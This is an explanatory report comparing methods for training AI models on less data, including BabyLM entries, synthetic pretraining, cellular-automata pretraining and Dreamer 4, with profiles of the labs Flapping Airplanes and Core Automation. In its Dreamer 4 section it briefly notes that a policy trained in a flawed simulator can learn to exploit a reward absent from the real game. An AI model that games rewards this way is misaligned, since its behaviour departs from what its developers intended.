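Nobody has tested this at the proposed scale. Gwern found essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large models. A model with 100 trillion parameters trained on 100 million words would have about 750,000 parameters per token, compared with 18 in the experiments by Mandal and colleagues and at most 7 in those by Kim and colleagues. Their results show that large models, strong weight decay and repetition reduce the amount of data needed, but not that anything special happens at a ratio 40,000 times higher.

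He suggests cheaper tests. One is to train small language models on arithmetic and judge them only on the hardest 0.1 percent of problems, where memorised answers and rough shortcuts fail. The catapulted models might start out worse but should improve faster with more training and eventually overtake ordinary models. Researchers could then look inside the winning model to see whether it had found a correct method of arithmetic. Another test is to train small image classifiers in this way and check whether they resist adversarial examples.

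Goedecke finds it hard to dispute that language models apply their knowledge less flexibly than people do. He hopes a large lab will try the idea, though he isn't sure he agrees with it. He writes of spending a few tens of billions of dollars, but he got an estimate of $3 billion to $10 billion from Anthropic's Fable model. The greater obstacle may be that the run would look like a failure until it succeeded, so executives would have to keep paying for weeks or months while the model showed no improvement on new text.

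As evidence against the proposal, Goedecke also notes that four years of the BabyLM Challenge have brought no sudden leap in ability, and neither did a separate experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were too small and perhaps trained too briefly. Mandal and colleagues combined cyclical learning rates with hundreds of epochs and saw only gradual improvement, but the same objection could apply to their runs.

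That answer could excuse almost any failure, so the results of the small tests are the best basis for taking the proposal seriously or dropping it. Even those tests would require patience. The catapulted models are supposed to look worse at first, so they would probably fail the quick, cheap trials that Ben Spector favours, whether or not the idea works.

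## Which other methods reduce the data a model needs?

With repetition, ensembles and larger networks, the model still learns by predicting missing tokens in human text. Researchers have also tried changing that task, adding training data that people didn't write, and replacing the procedure that uses the model's errors to update its parameters. Most of these methods use more computation to reduce the data needed, but one reduces both.

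### Child-sized training text

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on roughly as much language as a child hears. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The organisers supply a collection of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 percent of it is speech addressed to children, and that the rest includes children's books, film subtitles, adult conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English. Teams may use other text if they stay within the word limit.

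One of the main tests, BLiMP, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. EWoK works similarly but tests basic knowledge of the world, such as where things are and how they move. Random guessing scores about 50 percent on both. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, allows some extra training on each task.

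GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained one network on two older exercises. In the first, a GPT-style model is given "The cat" and predicts "sat". In the second, a BERT-style model is given "The cat ___ on the mat" and fills the gap using the words on both sides. Charpentier and Samuel had the network predict each hidden word at the position before it, as a GPT-style model does, so that the same parameters could learn from both exercises. They used a mix of 15 parts gap-filling to one part ordinary prediction.

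| Model | Training words | BLiMP | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' GPT-style baseline | 100 million | 73.1 | 69.0 | 52.1 |
| LTG-BERT, the design GPT-BERT builds on | 100 million | 85.3 | 77.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the organisers' baseline did with 100 million, but Charpentier and Samuel warn that their lead over the baseline may come mostly from longer training. Their larger model processed about 31 billion tokens, or roughly 200 passes through its 100 million words. LTG-BERT is a fairer comparison, and GPT-BERT beats it by only 0.8 to 3.6 points. A third of the training text also came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a language model that was trained on far more than 100 million words, so some of that model's knowledge may have reached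 GPT-BERT indirectly.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores generally rose with the amount of computation. The organisers thought hundreds of passes over the same text were unrealistic as a model of childhood and unfair to poorer research groups, so in 2025 they capped the number of words a model could read, counting repeats, at ten times the dataset's word limit. In an example from *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), reading a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words towards the cap but only a thousand towards the dataset limit.

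Limiting training to ten passes makes the tenfold saving more convincing. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues retrained GPT-BERT under this limit as a baseline for *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One version trained on 10 million words averaged 56.1 on the language tasks, while an ordinary GPT-2 trained for ten passes on 100 million words averaged 55.4. GPT-BERT had the smaller network and used a tenth as much text, so it also processed a tenth as many words over the ten passes. However, the organisers describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline, and a carefully tuned one would probably narrow the gap.

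GPT-BERT has been hard to improve on. The best Strict entry of 2025, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the strongest GPT-BERT baseline. In Strict-Small, a model trained most on the words it had the most trouble predicting scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard material, but changes to the network or the training task worked better. The Transmitter describes one exception from 2024, in which a team trained its model to fill in missing nouns and verbs first and words such as "the" and "and" later.

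Researchers were still experimenting with network design in 2026. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that can't use earlier utterances as context, which preserves the short sentences of speech addressed to children. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) uses more computation so that the model can have fewer parameters, which is a different aim from making it learn from less text.

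Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the challenge, trained on 100 million words or fewer, did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. A model evidently does not need trillions of tokens to learn English grammar, and much of the gap between the number of words a large model trains on and the number a person encounters is unrelated to grammar. The small models did worse than both Llama and people on GLUE. Another team found that models of this size are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

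They also failed to develop robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning is the closest thing today's models have to quick human learning, so this failure is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build a flexible learner from a child's worth of text.

### Adding images and a teacher

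Children learn words while looking at things, so the organisers added a track for text paired with images. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 only one team entered, and its model averaged 26.7 on the visual tests, while both baselines averaged more than 49. It also did worse on language. The organisers closed the track in 2026, though teams may still use images in the main tracks.

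This is weak evidence about the value of sight. The organisers supplied images that another network had converted into numbers, and Ganescu and colleagues argued that this conversion held the models back. They still beat the baselines with a model that adjusts how much it relies on the picture for each word. A captioned photograph is also a poor substitute for a toddler's experience of picking up a cup and hearing its name.

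Models in a track for learning from a teacher did little better. In the winning entry, a small model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' teacher-based baseline and 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT trained on text alone.

### Writing new text from old

One of the winning BabyLM entries in 2023 recombined sentences from its training data to make new examples. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a more ambitious version of this idea to collections of billions of tokens. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as unrelated to the others, but a novel and its screenplay, or a research paper and the code that implements it, have much in common. A model trained on those connections could learn more from the same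 data.

The method starts with a model that has had ordinary pretraining. A search program pairs documents on similar subjects, and the researchers train the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. They then run it on documents from the collection to produce many new ones. Finally, they train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

Yang and colleagues explain why this might work with a simple model of how people write. Suppose that each document expresses some underlying concept c. To get from document d₁ to a related document d₂, the writer has to work out which concept d₁ is about and then find another way to express it:

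P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁) dc.

Ordinary pretraining never directly trains a model to estimate the last factor, the probability of each concept given the first document. In one example, the model received a forum post reviewing San Diego's coffee houses and wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans.

In the smaller of two experiments, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens in total, but allowed it only 10 billion tokens of real text. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times. The new method used 75 billion synthetic tokens once each and repeated the real text 12.5 times. A third model, which the researchers call the oracle, trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition.

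| | Real text | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion training tokens | 10 billion | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points |
| 1 trillion training tokens | 50 billion | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points |

In average accuracy over six question-answering tests, synthetic text delivered 42 percent of the oracle's gain in the smaller experiment and 48 percent in the larger one. The result from the larger experiment is less certain because the gains were small and synthetic text appeared to help more than real text on two of the six tests, which suggests noise. In predicting unseen web text, the method's share of the oracle's gain fell from about half to about a sixth.

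These percentages allow a rough estimate of the data saved, though they are not themselves data savings. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of real text, 42 percent of the benefit of 20 times as much text is worth a factor of 20^0.42, or about 3.5. That is probably too high, because four passes through a text are nearly as good as fresh text, so a model with 50 billion real tokens should have done about as well as the oracle. On that assumption, the factor is 5^0.42, or about 2.

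The comparison equalizes computation only in the final training run and leaves out the computation used to prepare the synthetic text. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so generating 75 billion tokens adds at least an eighth to the computation of a 200-billion-token run. The method also requires a pretrained model. If that model gets a separate full training run, the total computation more than doubles.

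Automated checks also found factual mistakes in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. A stronger, separate model could write better text, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which such text was up to seven times as effective as real data. But the new model's improvement soon levels off near the ability of the model that wrote the text, and that stronger model must first be trained on a great deal of data.

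### Practising on patterns before language

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave their models training material that contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each following the same rule about its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have.

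Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells, with ten possible states per cell. Each sequence of grids followed a different rule, set by a tiny neural network with random parameters. They cut each grid into blocks of four cells, treated each of the 10,000 possible blocks as a token, and trained a Transformer to predict the next token. The model has to work out the current rule from the steps it has already seen and then apply it, so memorising earlier sequences helps little. To avoid dull sequences, the researchers discarded any that a file-compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

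After 164 million tokens of this, the models began ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or code. Lee and colleagues measured the benefit as

speed-up = tokens an ordinary model needs / (automaton tokens + text tokens the new model needs),

with both models reaching the same final score. On educational web text the speed-up was 1.3 for a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 1.6 for one with 3 billion. The larger model could match an ordinary one trained on 98 billion tokens after only about 61 billion. The automaton tokens added less than 0.2 percent to that training run, so the method saves computation as well as text.

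The researchers controlled their experiments well, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method. They also first trained some models on ordinary text instead of automata, and those models did worse even with ten times as many tokens in that stage. Early in training, a language model mostly learns shallow patterns, such as which words occur together. Automata don't contain such shortcuts, which may be why a small number of automata tokens helps so much.

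Most of the benefit lay in the attention layers. Resetting those layers to random values before the language stage removed more of the models' advantage than resetting any other part. Just after training on the automata, the models also had 22 times as many attention units that detect earlier repetitions of a pattern as untrained models did. These units are part of the in-context learning circuits that BabyLM models lack. Training on automata first might therefore help a model that sees only as much language as a child does, but Lee and colleagues used billions of tokens of language and did not test this.

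The gains on reasoning were uneven. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. With four attempts, accuracy on a broader collection of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. The improvement in programming was too small to be statistically reliable. The effect in larger models is also unclear. The benefit grew with model size on educational web pages but shrank on another collection of web text, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved by 8.6 percent in the smallest model and 5.8 percent in the largest. When the automata had ten or more cell states, the benefit of adding more automaton data peaked and then levelled off.

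In effect, the automata give the model a useful prior before it trains on any text. A short program can generate them, so the method illustrates, in a small and practical way, the idea that evolution could equip a brain to learn without storing much knowledge in the genome.

### Practising inside a world model

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next, given the current state of an environment and an action. Once it is accurate enough, the policy, which is the part of the system that chooses actions, can train inside it using the predicted results and rewards. Each hour of real experience can then support many hours of simulated training.

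EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned to play 26 Atari games from two hours of play on each, about as much practice as the human testers had, and its median score was slightly above theirs. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched through possible futures before choosing each move. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the approach to controlling simulated robots and beat DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose program, on 50 of 66 tasks.

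In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer 4, a system designed to play the much more complicated game Minecraft. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making tools and digging deep underground, and takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The system learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and never played the real game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to improve on them by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the players' actions.

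Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from about 100 times as much data, but it found a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. The 2,500 hours of recordings equal about five months of a person's waking life. Most people would learn the game in far less time, helped by what they already know about trees, tools and digging.

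Training a policy on imagined play takes computation, both to train a large video model and to run it for every imagined step. Dreamer 4's simulator runs at about the speed of the game on one graphics processor, so a thousand hours of imagined play takes about a thousand processor-hours. If the simulator makes mistakes, the policy can also learn to exploit a reward that would not exist in the real game.

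Byrnes objects when comparisons with people ignore imagined practice, but he accepts that the technique is useful to anyone with plenty of computation and strictly limited data. It suits robotics well, because real trials are slow and can break things, but is a poor fit for programming, where running the code usually takes less computation and is more accurate than imagining the result.

### Learning rules modelled on the brain

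Gradient descent needs a slope for every parameter, and backpropagation is the procedure that calculates them. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. For a network with one hidden layer, leaving out a factor for how responsive each unit is, the central step is

error at the hidden layer = Wᵀ × error at the output,

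where W holds the strengths of the connections from the hidden layer to the output, and Wᵀ is the same set of numbers arranged for the return journey.

The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation exactly. Synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, so the error would need a separate return path with the same connection strengths as the forward one. Nobody knows how the brain could keep the two matched. Backpropagation also has to store each layer's activity until the error arrives, and it alternates between a forward and a backward phase. Nerve cells seem to adjust their synapses using nearby signals while they carry on working. The brain might still approximate backpropagation in some other way.

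The simplest alternative, feedback alignment, replaces Wᵀ with fixed random numbers. The network can still learn because its forward connections gradually adapt until the random feedback points in a roughly useful direction. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next and adjusts its connections to reduce the local mismatch. Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, has no backward pass. Each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones.

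These methods have worked well on small tasks but less well on large ones. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues compared several of them on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photograph, using networks designed to be more like the brain than usual. Feedback alignment misclassified 93 percent of the images, compared with 71 percent for backpropagation in the same type of network. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues trained the return connections to match the forward ones and nearly equalled backpropagation on ImageNet with a standard network design.

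A method that computes almost the same gradients as backpropagation is useful to neuroscience, but it should need about as many examples. A 2024 proposal by Yuhang Song and colleagues is more promising for data efficiency. They proposed that the brain first works out what its nerve cells should have been doing and only then changes the connections between them. In small networks, this rule learned from fewer examples than backpropagation and disturbed older knowledge less. However, the network has to settle over many steps for each example, which makes the rule slow on ordinary processors.

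Backpropagation may not be the reason models need so much data, since models trained with it already learn unfamiliar puzzle games efficiently from a prompt. A new learning rule would help most with lasting skills, which require changes to the parameters.

### How the methods compare

The savings below use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Data saved | Effect on computation | Where the gain appeared |
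|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | About 10-fold against a lightly tuned GPT-2 | None extra under the 2025 rules, but the 2024 winner made about 200 passes | Basic language tests, with up to 100 million words |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Roughly 2- to 3.5-fold | More than double, if the first model gets a full run | General text, with up to 50 billion real tokens |
| Cellular automata | 1.3- to 1.6-fold | A net saving of up to about a third | Web text, mathematics and code, in models of up to 3 billion parameters |
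| Dreamer 4 | About 100-fold against an earlier agent | Training a video simulator and running it for every imagined step | Minecraft |
| Brain-like learning rules | None on large tasks | Often many extra steps per example | Image recognition and small networks |

On general text, the ensembles of Mandal and colleagues cut the data needed 12.9-fold, more than any other method here, but they took far more computation. Cellular automata cut it only slightly but add almost no computation. A developer who can still buy good text at a reasonable price would use the automata rather than the ensembles.

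Combining the methods would not reach the thousandfold gain that Asher Spector wants. Multiplying the most favourable figures for ensembles, synthetic documents and automata gives a gain of about 70 times, and the actual gain would probably be lower because ensembles and synthetic documents both extract more from the same text. Only Dreamer 4 comes within a factor of ten of his target, and it did so in a single game. Its method suits robotics, one of the fields he describes as short of data, but a firm with a few hundred recordings would have far less data than the 2,500 hours Dreamer 4 learned from.

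## What is known about the lab's own research?

Flapping Airplanes appears to have released no paper, code or model as of early December 2026. According to TBPN Digest, the lab planned at launch to "build in public" and release research artifacts soon. About a week later, IQ.wiki described its projects and methods as still secret.

Outsiders know about the lab's research from interviews, a talk at an investor's conference, and papers and blog posts that Ben Spector wrote at Stanford before the lab existed. In the interviews, the founders explain how they think about data efficiency but not what they have tried. The Stanford work is detailed and includes many measurements, but it is about making AI run faster on existing chips, not learning from less data.

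Ten months is a short time for research that Cahn expects to take five to ten years, and the lab has reason to keep secrets because it plans to sell its technology. The October investors may have seen private results, but outsiders can't yet compare the lab's methods with published ones, such as the ensembles that cut the data needed about 13-fold.

### The brain as a proof and a floor

The fullest account of the founders' thinking is TechCrunch's interview with all three, published on 16 February 2026. Smith called the brain an existence proof that today's methods aren't the only way to build an intelligent system, because it learns well by means that look very different from gradient descent. The same argument appears in the lab's description on startups.gallery, where the proof is described as "all around us".

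The brain does show that a physical system can learn from modest amounts of language, but not that a small company can work out how, or that the method would run well on a chip. People also start with learning rules shaped by evolution and spend years seeing and handling things, so a better learning algorithm may be only part of what today's models lack.

Ben Spector went further and called the brain "the floor" rather than the ceiling, arguing that it evolved under severe constraints that engineers don't share. Smith gave the example of a nerve cell, which takes about a millisecond to fire. In that time, an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can in principle do almost a trillion operations.

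The lab's name comes from the same line of thought. Ben compared today's large models to Boeing airliners and said the lab was not trying to build a bird, meaning a copy of the brain. A flapping airplane would be something in between, a machine that borrows what is useful from biology. According to IQ.wiki, the lab also uses the name to attract people who think in "out-of-distribution" ways. In machine learning, the term describes cases unlike anything in the training data. One of the lab's slogans is "let's give the models a childhood", but it hasn't said whether this describes a training method.

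Ben's background in computer systems gives him a more technical reason for not copying the brain. Neurons and silicon have different constraints, especially on moving data, so he expects good designs for the two to look different. A synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection, while a chip has to fetch a model's parameters from separate memory. By Nvidia's advertised figures, an H100 can do about 285 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a model had 100 trillion one-byte parameters, roughly one per synapse, the chip would need 30 seconds to read them once, even if they fitted in its memory. A design that suits silicon would therefore perform many operations with each parameter it fetches.

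This supports Ben's view of design but weakens his claim about the floor. How the brain learns may depend on having an enormous number of connections available at once, which is harder to provide in chips than in neurons. Faster arithmetic would not remove that difficulty.

### What the lab says it might change

The founders have named only a few possible changes, which The Decoder lists as new loss functions, possibly a replacement for gradient descent, and some "weird, new ideas". A new loss function would change what counts as a mistake during training. Replacing gradient descent would change how training adjusts the model's parameters in response to mistakes. The brain-like rules that researchers have tried so far have not reduced the amount of data needed for large tasks.

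These are options rather than a research plan. Index Ventures says the lab wants the freedom to pursue radical ideas "without being locked into a single technical path from day one". But Asher Spector wants a thousandfold improvement in data efficiency, which rules out some projects, since nobody expects to get that by adjusting the settings of an ordinary Transformer.

On launch day, Smith made the more ambitious claim that if the lab made models a million times more data-efficient, adapting AI to a particular industry would become a million times easier. This doesn't follow, because collecting data is only part of the work. A company would still have to connect the model to its software and check that it was reliable. If data accounts for 80 percent of the cost, making it free would only cut the total cost to a fifth.

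Asher gave TechCrunch three hypotheses about what data-efficient models would do better. One is that they would know fewer facts but reason better, because a model with less to memorise might have to understand more deeply what it does see. The evidence is mixed. Strong weight decay, which makes memorising harder, does help models trained on little text, but the small BabyLM models never developed a robust ability to learn from their prompts. Cutting the data is evidently not enough, so the lab would need a training method that makes a model understand more from less data. A fair test would put all the necessary facts in the prompt, so that the model was not penalised for anything it had never read.

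Asher also hypothesizes that post-training would become far more efficient, so that a couple of examples might be enough to introduce a model to a new field. This is the most promising of Asher's ideas, because people's clearest advantage over pretrained models is in lasting skills. Researchers could also measure it easily, by counting how many examples a model needs to reach a given score and checking whether it keeps its older skills. The lab could succeed at this even if pretraining still took trillions of tokens.

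Asher also thinks data efficiency could open up fields where AI has struggled for lack of data, such as robotics and scientific discovery. This is more a consequence of the other improvements than a prediction about how the models would think. Dreamer 4 greatly reduced the data needed in Minecraft, but its method may not work on a factory robot.

### Are radical ideas cheap to test?

Ben argued for radical ideas to TechCrunch on the grounds that most of them fail in a cheap first test, whereas confirming a small improvement takes a large experiment.

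As a hypothetical example, suppose a small test costs $2,000 and a large one costs $1 million. A lab tries 1,000 incremental ideas, of which 100 work. All 100 pass the small tests, but so do half of the other 900. The lab then has to run 550 large tests and spends about $552 million in total, or $5.5 million per success. Another lab tries 1,000 radical ideas, of which only 10 work. Five of those pass the small tests, along with about 10 of the bad ideas, so the lab runs 15 large tests. It spends $17 million in total, or $3.4 million per success, and each success is probably worth much more than an incremental one.

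The result depends heavily on how many of the good radical ideas pass the small test. If only one of the 10 does, the second lab spends $13 million on a single success and unknowingly rejects nine good ideas. Ben explains why bad radical ideas are cheap to reject, but not why good ones would pass the test.

The Transformer is an encouraging example. Gundlach and colleagues found it well ahead of the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations, about a second of work for an H100 at its advertised peak, and its lead grew with more computation. A lab could have spotted both the advantage and the trend with very cheap experiments, although most of the Transformer's value came from much larger models.

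Other advances, such as reasoning training, in-context learning and grokking, would have failed such a test, because they show little benefit until the model is capable enough or has trained long enough. Comparing several model sizes would help the lab recognise ideas that improve steadily with scale, but not ones that suddenly start working.

Small tests can also make a bad idea look good, as happened when early studies compared diffusion models with poorly tuned conventional ones. A lab that hires people for their unusual ideas will therefore need some of them to spend time improving the conventional models it compares those ideas with.

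Data efficiency is nevertheless better suited to cheap experiments than most AI research, because a small dataset is the very problem the lab wants to solve. Mandal and colleagues trained their ensemble on only 100 million tokens, though with repetition the models processed 96 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, this took

6 × 1.8 billion parameters × 96 billion tokens ≈ 10²¹ operations.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its advertised speed would take about 770 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, this would cost roughly $2,300. The lab's seed money could pay for thousands of experiments this size.

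But radical ideas can also be expensive. Gwern's catapulting proposal would cost an estimated $3 billion or more, over a million times as much. And even if a cheap experiment succeeds, the lab still has to find out whether the saving lasts when a model trains on trillions of tokens, which requires the expensive tests Ben hopes to avoid.

### Why launching many GPU kernels wastes time

Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes a conference the firm held in San Francisco on 20 April, with talks on subjects including "the frontier of data efficiency". The Flapping Airplanes founders declined to discuss their algorithms there and instead showed an internal virtual machine for GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that train and run most AI models. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a simpler computer, with its own set of instructions that it carries out on the real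 hardware.

The lab has not released the virtual machine or any measurements of its speed. Ben's research at Stanford is the best guide to how the machine might work, because he built a virtual instruction set for GPUs there.

A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel; Nvidia's B200 has 148. Programmers normally run a model on a GPU as a long series of kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as part of the attention calculation. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* that popular software used about a hundred kernels for each token a small Llama model produced.

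The chip loses time whenever it moves from one kernel to the next. It normally has to finish every piece of the first before starting the second. If a kernel has 512 equal pieces, the B200's 148 processors complete 444 in three rounds. In the last round, 68 processors handle the remaining pieces while the other 80 sit idle. Launching a kernel on an H100 also takes about 2.1 microseconds, or 1.3 with a shortcut Nvidia provides. The new kernel then has to fetch parameters from memory before it can start calculating.

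These delays matter because each operation is so short. When a model serves one user, the time is roughly

time per token = (size of parameters / memory speed) + (number of kernels × delay per kernel).

An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes 0.74 milliseconds per token to read the small Llama model's 2.48 gigabytes of parameters. A delay of 5 microseconds for each of 112 kernels adds another 0.56 milliseconds. These delays take up 43 percent of the chip's time and reduce its output from 1,350 tokens a second to about 770.

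### One large kernel with its own instructions

Ben's solution was to combine all the kernels into one megakernel, which the chip launches only once per token. Each processor runs an interpreter, a program that carries out a list of instructions, such as calculating one part of an attention layer. Each instruction has separate steps for loading data, calculating and storing the result, so the interpreter can load the parameters for the next instruction while the current one finishes.

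This requires space for the next instruction's parameters in each processor's fast memory, which is small. Spector and colleagues divided most of this memory into 13 pages. When an instruction no longer needs a page, the interpreter reassigns it to the next instruction, which can start filling it immediately.

With separate kernels, each kernel finishes before the next begins, but inside a megakernel a processor might start an instruction before its inputs exist. To prevent this, the researchers had each completed instruction add one to a counter. An instruction that depends on those results waits until the counter reaches the required number, so it can start as soon as its inputs are ready, even if other processors are still busy.

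The idea began with *ThunderMLA*, in which Spector, Singhal and colleagues merged the two kernels that DeepSeek's FlashMLA software used for attention. After the small Llama model, the Stanford group spread one with 70 billion parameters across eight H100s in *We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025). The group compared its later work mainly with SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models.

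| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for four prompts of very different lengths | FlashMLA | 41 microseconds instead of 52 |
| Attention for 132 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each | FlashMLA | 7.6% faster |
| Small Llama model on an H100, one user | SGLang | More than 1.5 times as fast |
| Small Llama model on an H100, one user | vLLM | Almost 2.5 times as fast |
| Small Llama model on a B200, one user | vLLM | More than 3.5 times as fast |
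| 70-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s, 65,536 prompts | SGLang | More than 22% higher throughput |

The largest gains came with a small model and a single user, where delays between kernels take up much of the time. A company serving thousands of people with a large model should expect a gain closer to the 22 percent. Much of that gain comes from using different parts of the chip at once, so that some processors can calculate while others read from memory or exchange results with another GPU. Processors also take new work from a shared list whenever they are free. Removing the list cut speed by 14 percent on the largest batch of requests, but using it slowed the smallest batch by about 2 percent.

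Even with the megakernel, the B200 ran well below its theoretical speed. In one 600-microsecond run, the chip spent 250 microseconds storing and reloading intermediate results and only 30 waiting for parameters. This illustrates the overhead of moving data that Ben describes. The researchers also warned that the software for the larger model was fragile research code they did not intend to support.

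All these results concern running a finished model, so they don't show that the lab can train one faster, let alone with less data. Better GPU software could still help the lab's main research. Existing kernels suit existing designs, and a new kind of network may run so slowly at first that researchers give up on it. Spector, Arora and colleagues (2025) called the difficulty of fitting AI designs to GPUs "a critical bottleneck in AI progress" in *ThunderKittens*, which presents a toolkit for building fast kernels from a few basic parts. A good virtual machine might let the lab try an unusual design without spending months writing special software for it.

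Engineers disagree about whether megakernels have a future. Latent Space's *Megakernels are so dead and so back*, from August 2026, quotes sceptics who consider them too hard to write and say companies often go back to separate kernels, which they can tune one at a time. Nvidia has designed its newer Rubin chips so that parts of a second kernel can start before the first has finished, which removes one of the delays megakernels avoid.

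The coding company Cursor had just released a megakernel for training, which it credited with a 41 percent increase in overall speed. Stuart Sul, who led the team, had worked on megakernels with Ben at Stanford. Cursor's result suggests that the approach can speed up training too. It also means that Flapping Airplanes is not the only company with this expertise, and the Stanford group had already made much of its code public.

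### From data to data and chips

The lab's pitch was about data in January and about both data and chips by October, and the virtual machine reflects that change. According to Stanciuc, Smith said in October that the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

The two aims fit together to some extent. Most known ways of saving data use more computation, so a lab that succeeds will want to get as much computation as possible from each chip. But the 10 percent improvement per chip that Asher hopes for would offset little of the roughly 74-fold increase in computation that Mandal and colleagues needed.

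The chip work may also be a hedge in case the research on data efficiency fails. Engineers can measure a faster kernel the same day, whereas a new way of learning might take years to find. A 10 percent gain looks realistic given Ben's record and would be valuable to any company with a large computing bill. The risk is that Nvidia could build similar improvements into its own chips and software, as it has begun to do with Rubin. Nvidia is also an investor in Flapping Airplanes, so it could gain from the lab's work either way.

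## How does Core Automation's bet compare?

Core Automation is a San Francisco research lab that Jerry Tworek founded in 2026 after almost seven years at OpenAI. Like the founders of Flapping Airplanes, Tworek thinks today's models need far too much data. He wants to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning after release. He also wants AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, to do much of the lab's research.

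### Why Tworek left OpenAI

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and later led the development of its first reasoning models. He left in January 2026 to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to a memo quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). The same article summarises a Financial Times report in which ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Wired's sources said he left because OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*. Both accounts could be true, but the second suggests that Tworek lost an argument about which research OpenAI should do, rather than about whether it should do research at all.

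Tworek told the podcast Core Memory that the large AI companies had become conservative. In his view, they all refine the same Transformer design, and their researchers earn too much to risk their jobs on an unlikely idea, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of another podcast interview, adds that customers can switch to a better model whenever they like, so a company that spends a year exploring may lose them. Tworek compared the result to commercial aircraft, which look alike because airlines all face the same costs.

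Tworek once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. He now believes that models also need continual learning and the ability to perceive more than text, but he still expects AGI by 2029 and is not predicting that the incumbents will stall. On that timeline, his own lab has about three years to make a difference, while David Cahn of Sequoia allows five to ten years for the kind of research he is funding at Flapping Airplanes.

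### Continual learning

Developers normally release models with fixed parameters, so a customer who corrects a mistake one day may have to correct it again the next. With continual learning, a model would keep updating its parameters from experience without losing what it had already learned. Tworek points out that people have no separate learning mode.

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new skill overwrites an old one. A model with only two parameters is enough to show it:

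output = (w₁ × first input) + (w₂ × second input).

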